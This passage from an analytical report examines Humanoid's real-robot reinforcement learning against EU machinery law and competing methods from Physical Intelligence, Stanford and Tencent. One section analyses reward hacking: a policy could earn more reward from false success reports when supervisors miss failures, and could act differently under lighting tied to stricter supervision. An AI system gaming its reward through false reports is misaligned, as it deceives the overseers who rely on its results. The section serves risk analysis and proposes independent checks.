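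China plans to make some of its standards mandatory. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on nine standards projects for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety. A separate ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and would limit emotional companionship.

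### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, in the middle of Schaeffler's first phase. The old directive still covers any robot that Humanoid first supplies before that date.

The Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. Its movements must stay within a defined task and space, even if its behavior changes through learning.

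The Regulation also limits remote supervision of autonomous machines to starting the machine, stopping it or moving it to a safe position, and the supervisor must be able to see the working area directly or indirectly. Humanoid plans to let operators give a robot hints or take over an arm, which would probably require a separate remote-control mode with its own safeguards. For example, a remotely controlled mobile machine has to stop if it loses the operator's signal.

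### Learning from a supervisor's interventions

Humanoid plans to treat interventions at customers' sites as part of the reward. If a supervisor has to correct or rescue a robot, the system will count that as a failure, and training will make the movements that led to it less likely.

The main benefit of learning after delivery is access to rare failures. Even at a 99.9% success rate, a hundred robots working at the Erlangen pace would fail about 48 times per shift, all under real working conditions. Supervisors have to deal with these failures anyway, so the company wouldn't need to stage them or pay people separately to label them.

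But fewer interventions don't always mean better work. If a robot picks the loose rings from the top of a bin and leaves the tangled ones at the bottom, supervisors may rarely step in, but somebody still has to empty the bin. Supervisors may also watch less closely as they come to trust the robots, so interventions could fall even if the policy stayed the same. Humanoid would need to track the finished work as well, and preferably keep comparing the policy with a frozen copy. Customers might object to that comparison, because an older, less capable version would do some of their work.

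Supervisors also differ in how long they wait before stepping in. Suppose a robot gets stuck in 10 of every 100 attempts and can free itself in five of those 10. A patient supervisor would step in five times, while one who acts immediately would step in 10 times and make the same policy look twice as bad. If the impatient supervisor always worked at night, training would penalize the robot more often under artificial light and might teach it to behave differently in that light. Some interventions have nothing to do with the policy, such as when a supervisor stops the robot to let a visitor pass. The software would need a reason for each intervention to score it fairly.

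When a supervisor intervenes, they show the robot what to do instead. Humanoid could use that correction as a new demonstration, as in DAgger, rather than only counting the intervention as a failure.

### When a false report looks like a success

Supervisors could miss failures like the false positives in Humanoid's handover tests. In the tests, each attempt was supposed to end with a person taking the item, so an empty hand was easy to notice. In a warehouse, the robot might drive away with nobody watching. If the software counted every completed attempt without an intervention as a success, the robot would receive the full reward for a false report.

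A false report could even earn more than a real pick, because later rewards are discounted more. With the discount factor from the earlier table, a false report after five seconds earns 0.78, while a real pick that takes 10 seconds earns 0.61. Even if the real pick always worked, supervisors would have to catch at least 22% of false reports to make it the better choice, assuming that a detected false report earns nothing.

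They would also have to catch false reports quickly. If someone notices the empty hand only a minute later, at the packing table, discounting reduces a penalty of 1 to about 0.05 at the moment of the false report. Training might then penalize the drive or the placing motion more than the failed grasp.

Humanoid hasn't reported that practice made false reports more common. Handover failures fell sharply overall, though the company hasn't said how many of them were false reports. The risk comes from treating the absence of an intervention as evidence of success instead of checking the result directly. An independent check would greatly reduce that risk. The wrist sensor might provide one, since a half-litre bottle of water pulls down with about 5 newtons. A camera at the packing table could provide another.

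Undetected errors could also spread beyond one robot. Humanoid stores every attempt and uses the data to train its next general model. If an attempt is mislabeled, later robots could start with the same mistake.

### Updating a machine after its safety assessment

Each round of learning changes how the robot moves, so the robot in the factory may no longer behave like the one inspectors assessed. The European Union doesn't automatically treat the changed robot as a new machine. That depends on whether the change is a *substantial modification*, which is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain additional protection. Updates that Humanoid plans in advance would fall outside this definition, but its original risk assessment has to cover foreseeable hazards from the robot's intended learning.

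Learning also mustn't change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard. A sensible design would therefore let training change how the robot grasps a tote, but not its force threshold, its maximum speed near people or where it may work. Humanoid's wrist stop fits this approach because it works independently of the policy. The company hasn't said whether the stop meets the requirements for protecting people.

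The law is stricter when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". An independent body then has to assess that part of the machine, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A VLA that only picks up totes probably doesn't count as a safety function, but it probably would if Humanoid also relied on it to recognize a worker and keep the arm away.

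The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so its exact meaning is unclear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term covers far more than many engineers assume. The term could apply only to systems that continue to learn in use, or also to systems that learned everything before delivery and no longer change.

The European Commission's guide to the Regulation is late. Four chapters have been published, but those on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished on 11 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The rules on AI in machines will change again. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this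 as reorganizing manufacturers' obligations rather than removing them, and notes that the effect will depend on the details.

Frequent updates would be a practical problem even with clear rules. At the Erlangen pace, one robot would need about two days to confirm a 99.9% success rate, so it couldn't fully test a new policy every day. A fleet of 100 could do it in half an hour, but only by using the untested policy on real work. Humanoid could try each update in simulation and then on a few robots away from people before sending it to the rest. That would make updates safer but lengthen each round of learning.

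## How the training times compare with other robot developers'

Other developers also improve VLAs through practice on real robots, and one team reports about 19 minutes per task, compared with Humanoid's three to five days. Humanoid says it was the first to publish this kind of training on a humanoid robot.

### Whether Humanoid was first

Humanoid believes that KinetIQ Ascend is the first published use of end-to-end RL to train "production VLAs" on real two-armed humanoids "under true deployment conditions". *End-to-end* means that the network goes directly from camera images to movements.

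The American company Physical Intelligence had met most of these conditions seven months earlier. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a complete flow-matching VLA on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. They mention earlier work by Zhai and colleagues and by Ghasemipour and colleagues, who trained simpler VLAs end to end on real robots, on tasks like moving a bowl or unfolding a mat. Humanoid's reference list includes an older Physical Intelligence model but none of these three papers.

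The RL-100 method in *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* also involves practice on real robots, but it is less comparable than it looks. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) classes it with methods that don't fine-tune a VLA.

"True deployment conditions" seems to mean that Humanoid's robots practised with the computers and software that customers will get. Physical Intelligence collected its box-folding attempts in a factory that used the boxes for packaging, so its conditions were arguably closer to real deployment. Humanoid hadn't made a commercial delivery, so "production" can't mean that the robots were already on sale.

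The claim's remaining qualifier is the word "humanoid". Physical Intelligence's robot is a pair of arms that can be mounted on a table. Alpha also has a torso to control, and its torso and idle arm were among the parts that drifted when training went wrong. But when Alpha stands at a bin and picks out rings, its job is much like that of a pair of arms. Humanoid's claim may be correct as worded, but it's narrow. A shorter summary on Humanoid's website leaves out "VLAs" and "bimanual", which makes the claim broader and easier to disprove.

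### Physical Intelligence's rounds of practice

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a blog post about the same model, compares the training to how a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher first shows the technique and then corrects mistakes, and the learner gets fast by practising alone.

The method, called RECAP, works in rounds. In each round, robots attempt a task several hundred times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The company then retrains the model on all the data it has collected for the task.

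A second network predicts how many steps remain until the task is finished. Suppose it predicts 400 steps for folding a shirt, and one second later, after 50 steps, it predicts 320. The robot got 80 steps closer in 50 steps, so its movements were 30 steps better than expected. If the robot had crumpled a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 450, its movements would have been 100 steps worse than expected.

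Training adds the words "Advantage: positive" to movements that score above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" to the rest. An operator's corrections always get the positive label. The VLA learns from both kinds of movement, and when the robot is working, the software gives the VLA the positive label so that it produces the better kind. This avoids calculating the probability of a flow-matching movement, which Humanoid calculates by adding noise.

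Amin and colleagues report numbers of attempts instead of hours, but each task had a time limit, which gives a rough upper bound on practice time. For making a double espresso, they collected 843 attempts with a limit of 200 seconds each, or at most 47 hours of practice, excluding resets. The number of successful drinks per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.

Folding T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts, at most 33 robot-hours. Four robots shared the work, so it could have fitted into a long working day. Throughput rose by 50%, with no human corrections. Assembling boxes took 1,920 attempts of up to ten minutes each. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

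Physical Intelligence's training times are similar to Humanoid's, although its tasks are longer and more complicated. The company also ran its espresso robot for 13 hours straight, which is good evidence of endurance, but it doesn't give the success rate for that run.

The company tested PPO, the algorithm Humanoid uses, on the laundry task, and it performed far worse than RECAP. But the company trained PPO on attempts by earlier versions of the policy. PPO works best with fresh attempts, which Humanoid's robots supply continuously, so the test doesn't show that Humanoid chose the wrong algorithm. Amin and colleagues consider PPO hard to use efficiently on real robots, but Humanoid's June results are some evidence that it can be practical.

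### What the 19 minutes count

Dong and colleagues, at Stanford University, tested EXPO-FT on eight tasks, including flipping a 3D-printed fried egg, scooping sweets, putting a flower into a bottle and knocking a pool ball into a pocket. The robot practised each task for 14 to 35 minutes (19 on average), then succeeded in all 30 test attempts at each one. Before practice, it had averaged 20.5 successes out of 30.

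EXPO-FT keeps training the VLA with its usual imitation loss and adds two smaller networks. For every decision, the VLA generates eight short movements, and the first network makes a slightly changed version of each. The second network, a critic, estimates how well each of the 16 movements will turn out, and the robot carries out the one it rates highest. A person watches and can take over with a 3D mouse.

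Unlike PPO, EXPO-FT also stores its attempts and learns from them repeatedly, which is probably a large part of why it needs so little practice. Its published settings imply that attempts lasted roughly 4 to 24 seconds, so the robot practised each task only about 50 to 270 times. Humanoid's robot could have made more than 15,000 attempts in its four-day tote run. Humanoid says its main focus is now learning more from each attempt.

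However, the 19 minutes cover only a small part of the work. At ten commands a second, the published number of commands closely matches the reported minutes, so the total seems to include only the time when the robot was acting. The robot also had to wait while the model updated, and on three of the tasks a person reset the scene between attempts. The team also recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and wrote a rule for detecting success, such as checking whether the lights had come on after the robot plugged them in.

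The perfect scores are also less conclusive than they look. After 30 successes in a row, the team can be 95% confident only that the robot succeeds more than about 90% of the time. Based on all 240 attempts, the average success rate across the eight tasks is probably above 98.7%. That is impressive for so little practice, but it doesn't show that EXPO-FT has reached the 99.9% Humanoid is aiming for.

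In follow-up tests with the egg and a cube-picking task, the robot still reached 30 successes out of 30 when it practiced without human corrections, but it took substantially longer. Learning was also slower without a pre-trained VLA, though the robot still succeeded. For short tasks like these, a large general model seems to save practice time but isn't essential.

### Tencent's pairs of mistakes and corrections

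*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes another way to use human corrections. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator stops it and moves it back to an earlier position. If an object has moved, someone puts it back too, using a saved camera image as a guide. The operator then shows the robot what it should have done.

This produces a bad movement and a good one from the same starting point. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the good movement and less likely to produce the bad one. The training doesn't need a reward or a critic, but somebody has to watch the robot and judge when it is going wrong.

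Tencent tested the method, FlowPRO, on a two-armed robot. After three rounds of practice, the robot put bottles into holders in 99% of attempts, capped a pen in 99% and plugged in a USB connector in 98%. Each figure is the average of three separately trained policies, each tested 100 times, so the results are more precise than EXPO-FT's. The paper doesn't include the number of hours the three rounds took.

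Both this paper and *EXPO-FT* compare the new method with the older approach of recording corrections and retraining, which Humanoid's results do not. In the Stanford tests, corrections alone raised the average success rate only from 68% to 74% with the same amount of practice, and they made the robot worse on the pool task. Corrections alone did much better in Tencent's tests, reaching 86% to 93% on the three tasks.

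These results support Humanoid's basic argument that learning from failures works better than only copying corrections, but they don't support a general claim of "days rather than months". In Tencent's tests, the older approach also produced a fairly reliable policy after the same three rounds, and the new method mostly added the last several percentage points. Those points matter a great deal for a factory because they cut the number of failures by more than three-quarters.

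### Quicker demonstrations

Developers can save time on demonstrations as well as practice. Tencent also taught robots new tasks using only demonstrations that people had recorded with hand-held grippers. It used 200 demonstrations, or 1.5 hours of data, to teach the Astribot S1 humanoid to find paper cups on a table and put them in a bin. It used another 300, or 1.2 hours, to teach a different robot to put a hair tie into one compartment of a box.

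In both cases, the model had already learned from more than 10,000 hours of other hand-held recordings. A company with such a model can add a task quickly, but developing the model takes a lot of preparation. The humanoid in this test learned only by imitation, so the test doesn't affect Humanoid's claim to be first with reinforcement learning.

### Why the results can't be ranked

The table shows the main results from practice on real robots. The hours for Physical Intelligence are upper limits calculated from the number of attempts and the time allowed for each.

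| Developer and hardware | Task | Practice | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, two-armed humanoid | Handing over bottles | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | Humanoid |
| Humanoid, two-armed humanoid | Lifting totes | About 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | Humanoid |
| Amin and colleagues, two fixed arms | Folding T-shirts and shorts | Up to 33 robot-hours | Above 90% afterwards | Physical Intelligence |
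| Amin and colleagues, two fixed arms | Making espresso | Up to 47 robot-hours | Above 90% afterwards, with about half as many failures | Physical Intelligence |
| Amin and colleagues, two fixed arms | Assembling boxes | Up to 320 robot-hours | About 90% afterwards for folding and labelling | Physical Intelligence |
| Dong and colleagues, one arm | Eight short tasks | 14–35 minutes each | 47–77% to 100% | Stanford team |
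| *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA*, two arms | Bottles, pen cap, USB | Three rounds, hours not published | 98–99% afterwards | Tencent |

Humanoid's three days are more than 200 times as long as EXPO-FT's 19 minutes, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Humanoid's figure covers continuous operation, while EXPO-FT's apparently leaves out every pause. Humanoid's robot also had to handle a cluttered tote, while the Stanford team's black pool ball always started somewhere along the same line.

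Small changes in the starting conditions can have a large effect on results. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that trains a robot from scratch with human help, achieved near-perfect results in its developers' tests. When the Stanford team let the objects start in a wider range of positions, it didn't pick up the cube once in 30 attempts. With more practice, it succeeded 27 times. A table that included only one of these three results would give a very different impression of HIL-SERL depending on which one it was.

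The teams also define success differently. The Stanford test allowed a little spilled candy, but Physical Intelligence counted spilling the coffee as a failure. Humanoid's handover score depends on its 30-second limit, and a longer limit might have raised the score without any change to the policy.

Each developer also measured its own results, and in each of the three research papers the developer's own method did best of those compared. Tencent's version of Physical Intelligence's method reached 95% on the same three tasks where FlowPRO reached 98% to 99%. The comparison was reasonably fair, since both methods had the same robot, starting policy and amount of data collection. But Tencent had to set up Physical Intelligence's method itself, and Physical Intelligence might have got better results with it.

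### What a shared test would need

A useful test would give every team the same robot, demonstrations and starting policy. It would include several tasks, at least one with a cluttered bin and one with a soft object, and specify where each object could start. Some of the objects should be new to the robot, because customers' objects often will be.

The organizers would need to time the whole process, from the first demonstration to the final test. They would record how long the robot practised, how long it waited for the model to update, and how many hours people spent on demonstrations, corrections and resets. A method that needs 20 minutes of robot time and constant supervision could be cheaper or more expensive than one that runs alone for three days, depending on what a robot and an operator cost.

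Someone other than the developers would then judge the attempts without knowing which policy was running. The robot should switch between the trained policies and a frozen copy of the starting policy throughout, as Humanoid's robots did. To reliably tell a 98% success rate from 99%, the judges would need about 2,300 attempts with each policy, which would take about 13 hours per policy at 20 seconds an attempt.

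An outside laboratory could already do much of this. Dong and colleagues have released their code, Tencent has released its code and model, and Chen and colleagues have described a method very close to Humanoid's. The laboratory would still need Humanoid's help to test KinetIQ Ascend itself, including the software that runs on Humanoid's robots.
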